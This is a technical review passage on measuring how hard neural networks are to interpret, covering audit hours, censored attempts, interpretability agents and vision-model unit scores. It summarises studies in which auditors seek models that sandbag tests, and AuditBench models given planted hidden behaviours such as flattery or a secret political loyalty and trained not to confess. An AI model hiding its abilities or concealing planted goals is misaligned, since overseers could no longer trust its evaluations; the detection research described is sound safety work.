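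Blind audits provide exact hours because the organisers limit them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a team of three or four people received five models and had to identify which were hiding some of their abilities during tests. The team had 40 person-hours for a practice game, 160 for the first phase of the final game, and 80 for a second phase with more methods. It classified one of the five models correctly after the first phase and two after the second, both fewer than expected from tossing a coin. Later analysis suggests that some checks the team had no time to finish would probably have corrected its verdicts on two more models.

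### What the figures leave out

These figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers stopped at different points. Comparing them directly would imply that Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a few hours per prompt, is easier to interpret than a tiny Python model that OpenAI designed to be readable, at a day per circuit. Gao and colleagues stopped when they had a tested account of how a model does a whole task. Anthropic's researchers stopped when they had an account of one prompt, and they took the attention patterns as given. Lieberum and colleagues published an explanation they knew was incomplete. Taylor and colleagues' auditors needed a verdict on each model, which doesn't require knowing its mechanism.

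The figures also give little information about failures. Gao and colleagues chose tasks that looked simple, so their figure of one researcher-day is probably lower than the average for all 20 of their tasks. At Anthropic's success rate of about a quarter, if each prompt takes three hours whether or not the analyst succeeds, each success takes about twelve hours.

Most of the figures exclude the time it takes to build tools. Taylor and colleagues counted time from when the team received the models, and the team could prepare its methods before that. For the Chinchilla study, two researchers wrote a codebase for small models, which a third then had to redesign extensively for large ones. In a post announcing the paper, Lieberum and colleagues wrote that the standard techniques still worked at this scale, but that applying them was "a massive infra pain".

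Whether to count such work can decide which network looks harder. If preparing the tools takes S hours, each explanation then takes h hours, and the analysts produce n explanations, the cost of each is

h + S/n.

Suppose one network needs 50 hours of preparation and 20 hours per explanation, and another needs 1,000 hours of preparation and 5 hours per explanation. For ten explanations, the average time per explanation, including preparation, is 25 hours for the first network and 105 for the second. For a hundred, the averages are 20.5 and 15 hours, so the second network takes less time to explain.

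Later analysts benefit from earlier work. Lieberum and colleagues knew about induction heads, so they could consider whether Chinchilla used a similar mechanism to find the letter of the correct answer. They could rule this out from the attention patterns, because the heads attended to the letters and not to the text of the answers. The first people to study induction heads had no list of known mechanisms to check. Hours per circuit could therefore fall from one year to the next because analysts know more mechanisms, even if the newer networks are no simpler.

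### Counting the unfinished attempts

To be usable, the measure needs a fixed stopping point. Before the analyst starts, someone else sets aside some cases and chooses a pass mark. The analyst uses the explanation to predict what the model will do in these cases. Timing stops when the predictions reach the pass mark.

The test cases have to be ones that a person couldn't predict without the explanation. Anyone who knows Python can predict that a good model will close a string with the same quotation mark that opened it, but Gao and colleagues had to understand the mechanism to predict that a model would misjudge long nested lists. The choice of cases also determines whether an attempt counts as finished. The explanation of Chinchilla's correct letter heads might pass a test with the letters A to D but would probably fail one with random letters, and then the same hours would count toward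 an unfinished attempt.

If an analyst stops after 40 hours without passing, we know only that reaching an explanation would have taken more than 40 hours. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Leaving censored attempts out of the average is a mistake because it discards this information.

In the following invented example, analysts make ten attempts on each of two models, with a limit of 40 hours per attempt.

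| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to pass | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 8, 10, 12, 14, 15, 16, 18, 20, 22 |
| Unfinished at 40 hours | 6 | 1 |
| Average of the finished attempts | 7 | 15 |
| Median of all ten attempts | over 40 | 15.5 |
| Total hours per explanation | 67 | 19 |

Including failed attempts, the analysts spent 268 hours on A and got four explanations, and spent 175 hours on B and got nine, so B was easier. Reporting only the successes would make A look about twice as easy as B.

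The ranking of the two models also depends on how many hours the analyst has. After 10 hours, four attempts on A have passed and only two on B. The models are level at 14 hours, and B is ahead from 15 hours on. This pattern could arise if A has a few very simple mechanisms and many intractable ones. An auditor with one day per behaviour would do better with A, but one who needs to explain most of the behaviours would do better with B. Publishing the share of attempts still unfinished at each time is therefore more informative than publishing a single average.

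If attempts end at different times, the usual way to calculate this share is the Kaplan–Meier estimate,

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ),

where the product runs over all times up to t at which an attempt passed, dᵢ is the number that passed at that time, and nᵢ is the number still running just before it. The formula assumes that the attempts that ended early would have gone like those that continued. Suppose the analysts give up on A's six intractable behaviours after 5 hours instead of 40. The estimate is then 0.9 after 4 hours, 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 after 6, and 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 after 8. This puts the median at 8 hours, although most of the attempts had failed. Analysts therefore have to keep going until the limit, even when an attempt looks hopeless.

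### Agents in place of people

Comparing two models in the invented example took 443 hours, about eleven working weeks for one person. Language-model agents, which plan and run experiments with software tools, could make such comparisons practical. They can also start each attempt with no memory of the previous one, so practice on one model doesn't help them with the next.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a budget in tokens instead of hours. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. The agent investigated a model until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses at the behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

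The models had the same architecture, size and set of planted behaviours, but some had trained on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations that displayed it. The researchers had also trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The best tool used a second model to write many openings for the target to continue. With it, the agent succeeded in 87% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, and in 83% with the stronger. The tool helped much less on conversation-trained models, and hardly at all after the stronger training. So training can greatly affect how hard a behaviour is to find, even when the architecture stays the same.

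The result also depends on the tools. In ordinary chat, the agent identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a tendency to defer to users in 17. When it could also read transcripts from another auditing program, it identified the animal welfare behaviour in 37 runs and the tendency to defer in 41.

A success rate at 25,000 tokens gives only one point on the curve of unfinished attempts. It doesn't show whether the agent could have succeeded with 5,000 tokens, or what it would find with 100,000. Tokens are also a poor substitute for hours when people and agents share the work. Anthropic ran a blind game in which a human auditor and an auditing agent together had to find three saboteurs among five models. When the agent does more of the work in such a team, the audit takes fewer human hours, even though the models are no easier to interpret.

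### Grading agents against published explanations

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent explain mechanisms, which is harder than finding a planted behaviour. They told the agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, which parts made up each of six circuits that people had already explained. For each part, the agent proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and revised its view, making an average of 14 tool calls over four or five rounds. Claude then grouped parts that seemed to do the same job. A judge, GPT-5, matched the agent's descriptions to those in the published analyses.

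The agent did fairly well but didn't consistently match the human explanations. A simpler system, which received a fixed batch of experimental results and wrote its description in one go, did about as well. Extra rounds didn't reliably improve the score on this test, so the number of rounds would be a poor measure of how hard a circuit is to interpret.

The published explanations were also an unreliable standard. One analysis had labelled a head in Pythia-160m a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent can therefore lose marks for describing such a head correctly. Comparing only final descriptions also doesn't measure how the agent reached them, so an agent that guesses correctly scores as well as one that finds the answer through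 careful experiments.

A worse problem is that the agent may have memorized the answer. Claude could list the heads in the IOI circuit and their roles without running any experiments, and the judge showed signs of having memorized them too. On another task, Claude guessed an algorithm close to the published one. To test whether the agent used its evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results for IOI with scrambled ones. Performance fell substantially once the scrambled share exceeded 70%, so memorization can't explain all of the agent's performance. Below that share, performance barely fell, either because Claude had memorized the circuit or because it could filter out the scrambled results. In a comparison, a network that contains a famous circuit may look easy to interpret merely because people have written so much about the circuit.

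Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs no published explanation. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so the size of the change can serve as a distance between them. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The score is the average of

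(b − a) / max(a, b),

which is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and negative if heads are closer to another group than to their own. For IOI in GPT-2 small, random groups scored −0.28, the human groups 0.21, and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. The score tests only the grouping, so a perfect grouping with false descriptions would pass.

### Agents on circuits with known answers

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided famous circuits by using 84 small transformers whose mechanisms come from short programs. For each of the circuits' 163 parts, their agent observes the part's activity, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by changing activations. If all three tries fail, the agent keeps the last hypothesis as a tentative explanation.

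Parts that remain unresolved after three tries resemble censored attempts, but an agent can run out of tries for reasons unrelated to the circuit. Khan and colleagues tried four models. Human raters judged GPT-5.4's test plans the soundest, but only 52% of its code ran without error, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 also left more parts unresolved than the other two leading models. The number of unresolved parts therefore depends on the agent's programming skill as well as the circuit's difficulty.

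The agent also had to choose one of five labels for each part's role. The three leading models were right 74–79% of the time, but always choosing the most common label would be right 44% of the time, which makes their scores less impressive.

Khan and colleagues compared their agent with Claude Code, a general programming agent, on 31 of the circuits. The two agents correctly described the overall task equally often. But Claude Code tested its explanation by intervening in the network in only 15 cases, and in four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. In those four cases, the time until a correct description of the task would be very short and would not measure how hard the mechanism is to understand.

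Lastly, the researchers tried the agent on a ten-part circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. The table shows the quality of the agent's descriptions, where a correct description scores 1, a partly correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0.

| Model behind the agent | 84 small transformers | Circuit in Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
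| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.20 |

The circuit in the real language model looks easier to explain than the small transformers when Claude or GPT-5.4 is the analyst, but much harder when Gemini is. Ten parts are a small sample, and the grading differed, since people rated the Llama descriptions while the other column uses the lower score from two model judges. A plausible reason for the gap between the agents on Llama is that Gemini often described parts of the circuit as causes when their activity points to the right answer but intervening on them has little effect.

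## What did comparing hundreds of vision models with one measure show?

When Khan and colleagues changed the model behind their agent, a different one of the two sets of circuits looked harder. So to compare networks, researchers have to use the same test and the same analyst for every network. Vision researchers have come closest to this, partly because image classifiers all accept the same pictures and almost anyone can judge whether two pictures look alike.

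### Choosing between two images

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether units in larger vision models are easier to understand. They had two reasons to expect this. A larger network has more units, so it has less need to represent several features with the same unit. And models trained on more images make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features people would also use.

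A unit here is usually a channel, a pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image. A participant sees nine images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The participant also sees two new images, one from each extreme, and must pick the one that activates the unit strongly. If the nine strong images all contain spirals, for example, the participant should pick an image of a snail over one of a fence. The unit's score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

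The study covered nine models, from GoogLeNet, which is almost ten years old and has 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, which has 89 million. Their training sets ranged from 1 million to 400 million images. The researchers drew about 84 random units per model and showed each to 30 people. They collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks.

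Participants were right about 80% of the time for every model. Neither a larger model nor a larger dataset helped, and no model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. ConvNeXt and ViT, the most recent designs in the study, did slightly worse. (ViT, the vision transformer, cuts an image into patches and processes them like tokens.) Synthetic images optimised to activate the unit were less helpful than example photographs for all seven models tested with them. The researchers left the two vision transformers out of this test because there was no generally accepted way to make such images for them.

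The 80% figure applies only to extreme cases, because the new images were those that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme images. Scores fell sharply even when the strong image still activated the unit more strongly than 99% of ImageNet images did, and they fell almost to chance when the examples were synthetic. Participants could therefore recognise what activates a unit most but not predict its behaviour in general.

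### A machine in place of the participants

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units with people would cost around $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) therefore automated the task in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, much as explanation scores for text use a language model instead of people to make predictions. They used DreamSim, a model trained to rate the similarity of two images as people do.

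Let E⁺ be the images that activate the unit strongly and E⁻ those that activate it weakly. For a new image q, the program calculates

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻),

where s is the average similarity between q and the images in a set. If q⁺ is the new image that activates the unit strongly and q⁻ the one that activates it weakly, the probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α(Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻))).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and the constant α sets how confident the program is. The machine interpretability score (MIS) is the average of p over 20 such choices.

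Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has similarities of 0.4 and 0.5. Then Δ is 0.3 for q⁺ and −0.1 for q⁻, a difference of 0.4. If α is 6, p is about 0.92. If each new image were equally similar to both sets, p would be 0.5.

The researchers set α using 5% of the units that people had scored, and compared the MIS with the human scores. The correlation was 0.98 for model averages and 0.80 for single units. Because only about 30 people had judged each unit, noise in the human scores would have limited even a perfect measure to a correlation of about 0.82. They also used the MIS to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks, and tested 236 new participants on them. People did best on high-scoring units and worst on low-scoring ones. The MIS is therefore a good substitute for the human task, but any flaw in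 that task probably affects the MIS too.

### Results for 835 models

Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest.

The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every model, so most of the difference between models came from their worst units. Some models had a separate cluster of units just above 0.5, which are close to unrecognisable. In a hypothetical model whose clear units score 0.92 and opaque units score 0.55, the average is 0.90 if 5% of the units are opaque and 0.83 if 25% are. That difference is most of the gap between the best and worst of the 835 models, even though the clear units are equally clear in both cases. It would matter little to an auditor who could ignore the opaque units, but whether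 she can depends on how much they affect the output, which the MIS doesn't measure.

Models that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. That would mean differences in accuracy account for roughly a quarter of the variation in the models' average scores. The 2023 study found no such relation for photographs, but it compared only nine models.

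The same pattern appeared within a single ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, which the researchers scored after every pass through its training data. Its MIS was above chance before training, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. It rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined as accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, when the score falls, each unit may still have one meaning that is hard to recognise from examples, rather than responding to several unrelated features.

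Scores also varied with a layer's position in the network. They started high, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose steadily after that, and fell again in the last tenth. Units in wider layers scored higher, as expected if extra units reduce superposition. The correlation with width was 0.94 for convolutional and linear layers and 0.41 for batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations. However, the researchers calculated the 0.94 figure from the averages of only five groups of layers, which hides the variation within each group.

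These results suggest no simple relationship between a model's size and its score. A larger model may have wider layers, which tend to score higher, but it may also be more accurate, and more accurate models tend to score lower. The results also cover only vision models, and larger protein models can score better than smaller ones.

### One concept per unit

The task assumes that each feature is the activation of one unit, not a pattern spread over many. Zimmermann and colleagues call this "an explicit assumption" of their approach in the 2023 paper. They argue that looking at single units can't be entirely misguided, because participants did better than chance, but they add that this result doesn't rule out other ways of encoding features.

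Suppose that one unit in a network is active for wheels or fur, a second for wheels or grass, and a third for fur or grass. The images that activate each unit most strongly include two different subjects, so each unit looks hard to interpret. But adding the first two activations, subtracting the third and halving the result gives a signal for wheels alone. A second network with separate units for wheels, fur and grass holds the same information and could produce the same outputs. The second network would probably score higher on the MIS, but an analyst who looked for directions instead of units could find both networks equally easy to interpret.

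This matters for rankings if some models spread their features more than others. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) write in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that their earlier experiments with convolutional networks showed that superposition affects some models more than others, so scoring neurons can hide differences between models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that for AlexNet, an early image classifier, single neurons were less complete and less interpretable than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. But when Zimmermann and colleagues applied the MIS to two kinds of SAE, they found no systematic difference between the SAEs' features and the original units. They describe this test as exploratory, and it is still unclear how much the ranking of the 835 models would change if researchers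 scored directions instead of neurons.

Even a perfect score for every unit would not explain the network's circuits. A participant might recognise the units for wheels and windows without knowing how later layers combine them or whether the network uses them to identify a car. In terms of the definition of difficulty, the MIS measures how well one tool (a set of example images) works for one step (describing the parts).

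### Choosing by elimination

The human task has another weakness. A participant who doesn't know what activates a unit may still choose correctly by noticing, for example, that the weak examples all show corn and rejecting the new image with corn in it. To measure this effect, Colin and colleagues replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which contain almost no information about what activates it. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

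In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Relative to these new baselines, ResNet-50 is 23 points above chance and ViT-B/32 about 26, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the order reverses. But this depends on the method of correction. ResNet-50 had only 40 points left to gain above its baseline, while ViT-B/32 had 46. Dividing by these gives

(0.83 − 0.60)/0.40 = 0.575 and (0.80 − 0.536)/0.464 = 0.569,

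which is practically a tie. The baselines are themselves uncertain by about two points each. The safer conclusion is that the original gap of three points was no evidence that ResNet-50 is easier to interpret.

The MIS probably has the same problem, because its formula also uses similarity to the weak examples. The two baselines differ by 6.4 points, while only about 11 points separate the best of the 835 models from the worst. Small differences in that ranking therefore mean little without a baseline for each model. The control experiment would at least be easy to repeat with a machine as the participant.

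Colin and colleagues showed participants examples of a feature, with heatmaps of where it was active. Participants then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image or described it in words, rather than choosing between two images. The features came from SAEs, so the test did not rely on single units. The researchers chose features that mattered for classifying a fixed set of 559 images, so that the features played comparable roles across models.

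For the clicks, a score of 50 corresponds to chance. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, scored each description by comparing it with the parts of the images that activated the feature most. Unrelated descriptions scored about 0.19. The table shows the median scores for six vision transformers, based on about 13,400 responses to both tasks.

| Model | Training | Clicks | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
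| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 79.7 | 0.266 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 71.4 | 0.253 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 |

The last four are foundation models, which developers train on large collections of images for general use. All four scored below ViT-B, which is about the same size. This supports the earlier finding that newer, more capable vision models are no easier to interpret. The larger of the two models trained on labels did better on clicks and equally well on descriptions, but one pair is too few to show whether size helps.

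Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance, and conclude that the two are largely independent. But with only six models, a correlation has to be around 0.8 in either direction to be significant. The correlations with ImageNet accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60, close to the MIS result for 835 models. The results from the six models are therefore compatible with either no relation or a moderately negative one.

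Participants were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, although that model scored lowest on clicks and second-lowest on descriptions. Asking people how well they understand a feature would have given a different ranking from testing them.

### Clarity

A cheaper measure needs neither participants nor new test images. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, take the images that activate a neuron most, crop them to the relevant part, and convert each into a list of numbers v with a model such as CLIP. The neuron's Clarity is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of these lists:

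Clarity = (1 / n(n − 1)) Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j,

where n is the number of images. If a neuron's ten strongest images show five cats and five cars, with a similarity of 0.8 within each group and 0.2 between them, its Clarity is 0.47. A neuron with only cats would score 0.8. Dreyer and colleagues compared Clarity and two related measures with the judgements of more than 218 people and found correlations above 0.74.

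ResNets scored higher on clarity than vision transformers, as in the earlier ordering, but the relationship with performance was different. Smaller and less accurate convolutional networks usually scored lower, and a more accurate ResNet-50 that was trained for longer scored higher than the original.

One possible reason is that Dreyer and colleagues scored only the penultimate layer, whereas the MIS averages covered nearly all layers. Longer training seems to make neurons near the output more specific to one class. For example, the original ResNet-50 had one concept for both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a mop-like coat, while the better-trained version had a separate concept for the dog. Longer training could therefore make neurons near the output easier to interpret and those in earlier layers harder to interpret. Nobody appears to have checked this by applying both measures to the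 same layers.

Clarity scores also need to be compared with a baseline, which varies between sets of images. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) report a baseline of 0.485 for the ImageNet images as a whole, compared with about 0.52 for the features of two published SAEs and 0.56 for the more interpretable of two models they trained to have sparse activations. On another set of images, the baseline was 0.422, so a Clarity of 0.5 would be well above the baseline there but barely above it on ImageNet.

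The sparse models are also evidence that accuracy and interpretability don't have to conflict. The one with a Clarity of 0.56 averaged 75.1% accuracy on six classification tests, the same as an ordinary CLIP model, though it was worse at matching images with captions. The negative correlation across 835 models comes from networks that developers built mostly for accuracy, and it may not hold for networks built to be interpretable.

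### Matching features to labels

The oldest of these comparisons gave almost the opposite ranking. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared the places where each unit was active with regions that people had labelled as particular objects, materials or textures, then counted how many different concepts had a matching unit. ResNet came first, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet (which later topped the MIS ranking) and AlexNet. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) also divided the count by the number of units in the layer, which put VGG first. The count measures how many concepts a network covers, and a network with more units has more chances to match one. The MIS average measures how recognisable a typical unit is, even if many units detect the same thing, so GoogLeNet can do well on it and poorly on the count.

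Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, apply labels to SAE features instead of units. They measure how well a feature matches a label with the F₁ score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For example, if 100 images show a bird with a striped belly and a feature is active on 80 images, including 60 of those, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60, and its F₁ is 0.67. Because an SAE may split one concept over several features, the method can combine features and count the group as active if any member is. A larger dictionary produces more matches by chance, so they correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE.

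A feature can match a label for the wrong reason, for instance by detecting a background that often occurs with striped birds. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a plain or a striped belly, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off with that attribute. For SAEs trained on CLIP and DINOv2, larger dictionaries matched the labels better, but their features tended to respond less reliably to these changes, so medium-sized dictionaries gave the best compromise.

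The study compares SAEs and doesn't rank the vision models, so it can't confirm or overturn the earlier ordering. Anyone who used its scores to compare CLIP with DINOv2 would have to justify the dictionary size chosen for each. The result would also depend on the list of labels, because a feature that people could easily recognise doesn't count towards the score if nobody has labelled it.

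## How much of a difference in scores comes from the architecture?

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026), a single-author preprint, argues that how hard a language model is to interpret depends more on the design of its attention heads than on its size. People usually attribute such differences to size. The evidence comes from two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5.

An attention head uses three kinds of numbers. A query represents what the current position is looking for, a key represents what another position has to offer, and a value is the information the head copies if the two match. For head i,

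outputᵢ = softmax(QᵢKᵢᵀ / √d) Vᵢ,

where the softmax turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and d is the length of a query. In multi-head attention, which Pythia uses, each head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses, several query heads share one set of keys and values, called a key-value head. Sharing saves memory while the model generates text. Each layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads but only 4 key-value heads, so each key-value head serves 7 query heads.

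Venkatesh ablated heads on three tasks: choosing the right name (IOI), completing repeated sequences of random tokens (induction), and recalling facts such as the capital of France. The top head score is the drop in performance from ablating the most important head. The other metric, heads-to-80%, is the number of heads one has to ablate, in order of importance, to cause 80% damage. The table shows heads-to-80% for each model. The second-to-last column uses facts that the model recalls correctly, and the last column uses facts that all three models in its family recall correctly.

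| Model | IOI | Induction | Facts the model knows | Facts the family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | cannot do the task | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

In every column, the highest Qwen2.5 figure is below the lowest Pythia figure, while size has no consistent effect. Venkatesh concludes that architecture is a more reliable predictor of circuit concentration than size. Most leading models use grouped-query attention or something like it, so they may be easier to study than people assume.

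### What one ablation removes

The counts for the two families are in different units. In Pythia, one ablation removes one query head. In Qwen2.5, according to the preprint's appendix, ablating a key-value head disables every query head that shares it. The five most important heads for IOI in Qwen2.5-1.5B are query heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, which all share one key-value head, so the ranking may record the same ablation five times.

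Counting query heads in both families gives a different picture for the two largest models.

| Task | Heads removed in Pythia-6.9B | Ablations in Qwen2.5-7B | Query heads these disable |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Induction | 28 | 6 | up to 42 |
| Facts the model knows | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Facts the family knows | 93 | 1 | 7 |

Pythia now has the smaller count in three of the four rows. Dividing by the number of heads gives the same result. Pythia-6.9B has 1,024 heads and Qwen2.5-7B has 784 query heads, so the induction figures are 2.7% for Pythia and up to 5.4% for Qwen. Shares also have a drawback, because adding 500 idle heads to a model would make its circuits look more concentrated.

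The larger counts for Qwen2.5 don't show that its circuits are more spread out, either, because the task may need only one of the seven query heads that each ablation removes together. The seven heads share one set of values, which is an argument for the original count, but each has its own attention pattern, so an analyst still has seven patterns to explain. Ablating the outputs of single query heads in Qwen2.5 would show how many of the seven the task needs. Ablating Pythia's heads in blocks of seven would show how much of the original gap comes from grouping alone.

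The comparison that still favours Qwen2.5, with 7 heads against 93 for Pythia-6.9B, has other problems. Each family was tested only on facts that all its models get right, 84 for Pythia and 230 for Qwen2.5, so the test sets differed. The prompts also differed, since Pythia completed sentences while Qwen2.5 answered questions. Changing only the choice of facts raises the count for Pythia-6.9B from 4 heads to 93. The count for Pythia-160M is 135 of its 144 heads, which hardly describes a circuit.

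The top head score also needs normalising. On IOI, it is 1.860 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.231 for Pythia-1.4B, a ratio of eight. But Qwen2.5-1.5B also had a larger original logit difference, 1.368 compared with 0.408. Dividing each model's score by this difference reduces the ratio to 2.4.

### A circuit or a fragile point

In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important heads for IOI and for factual recall share a key-value head in layer 0. Choosing between "Mary" and "John" has little in common with recalling that Paris is the capital of France, except that both require processing the input text. A component used in both tasks probably does something general, such as preparing tokens for later layers. If so, ablating it would break many other tasks too, and finding it would explain little about how the model performs any of them.

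As a control, Venkatesh ablated a random head in a middle layer, which did no damage. This shows that losing a head doesn't always harm the model, but not that the head in layer 0 is specific to names or facts. Measuring the damage on ordinary text would help settle whether it is. Ablation damage also shows only that a part is necessary, and one head in layer 0 can't be sufficient for IOI because later layers still have to turn its output into a choice of name.

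The effect of the ablation on IOI is ambiguous. If the ablation only removed information about which name was correct, a model's logit difference would fall to about zero. In the two smaller Qwen2.5 models it became negative, meaning the wrong name had a higher logit than the correct one. This suggests that the rest of the mechanism was still running on damaged input.

Ablation had already singled out layer 0 in Mamba, a model without attention. Mamba is a state space model, which compresses the text so far into a state of fixed size and updates that state with every token. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ablated single layers of a 48-layer version, and the results suggested that layers 0 and 39 were crucial for IOI. They then looked for small sets of layers that could do the task if only those layers passed task-relevant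 information between tokens. Layer 39 was in every set they found, but layer 0 was in only 18%. Layer 0 seems to mostly process each token without moving information between tokens, so it matters to the task without tracking who gave what to whom. An attention head can also work this way, by attending to its own position, but Venkatesh doesn't report where the crucial Qwen2.5 head attends.

Venkatesh also reports a "phase transition" in factual recall between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but the preprint contradicts itself on the evidence. In one passage the 0.5B model needs eight ablations, but in the table it needs one. If the table is right, the number of ablations is the same at every size, and only the location of the most important head changes, from layer 4 to layer 0. Either way, three models are too few to distinguish a sudden transition from a gradual one.

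### Retraining models and swapping parts

Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and training procedure, any of which could be responsible for the gap. Venkatesh acknowledges this and writes that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models trained with and without it.

Two training runs with the same architecture and data can produce different attention heads. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers in 26 configurations, repeating most of them 50 times from different random starting points. For each head in one run, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another run. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in layer 1 but only 0.70 in layer 5. Adding weight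 decay, a training setting that keeps weights small, made the heads much more consistent across runs.

These figures measure whether heads recur, not how many a circuit needs, so they can't provide an error bar for the 28 and the 6. But they are a reason to doubt that one trained model is a fair sample of its architecture. Venkatesh found some of Pythia's top heads in the middle layers, where the copies differ most.

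In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) came closer to a controlled experiment. They trained small models on the same data and with nearly the same layout, and changed only the component that moves information between positions, except that Mamba also lacked the MLP blocks the others had. The models had to look up a value in a list of pairs. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", for example, the answer is 3.

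To find the mechanism, the researchers changed the first C, which removed the information needed for the answer. They then restored the original activation at a single position between the first and second layers. In a transformer, restoring the activation at the 3 recovered the answer, so the first layer had recorded there that the 3 belonged to C, as in the induction circuit. In Mamba, restoring the activation at the 3 didn't help, but restoring it at the final C usually did, so the first layer seemed to retrieve the answer in one step.

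Interventions inside Mamba's layers changed this account. Each layer begins with a short convolution that mixes each position with the few before it. In most of the models that had learned the task, the convolution carried information about C to the position of the next key, F, and the state space component then retrieved the answer from there. Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba performs induction after all, with both steps in a single layer. Mamba's circuit therefore uses half as many layers as the transformer's, although both algorithms have the same number of steps.

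Mamba could no longer learn the original task after the convolution was removed. It could still learn a harder version, in which the two members of a pair need not be adjacent, and it used two layers for induction, as a transformer does. So changing one component while keeping the data fixed can change how many layers a mechanism occupies. The experiments use artificial tasks and don't test grouped-query attention, but they show what a controlled test of Venkatesh's claim could look like.

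### Neurons, features and dictionaries

Two architectures can look similar if you compare their features but not if you compare their neurons. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with 24,576 features on Pythia-160M and on a Mamba model of similar size with the same tokenizer and training data. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most. These best correlations averaged 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models with different random seeds and 0.81 between two SAEs trained on the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. When the researchers compared neurons instead, they found almost no similarity.

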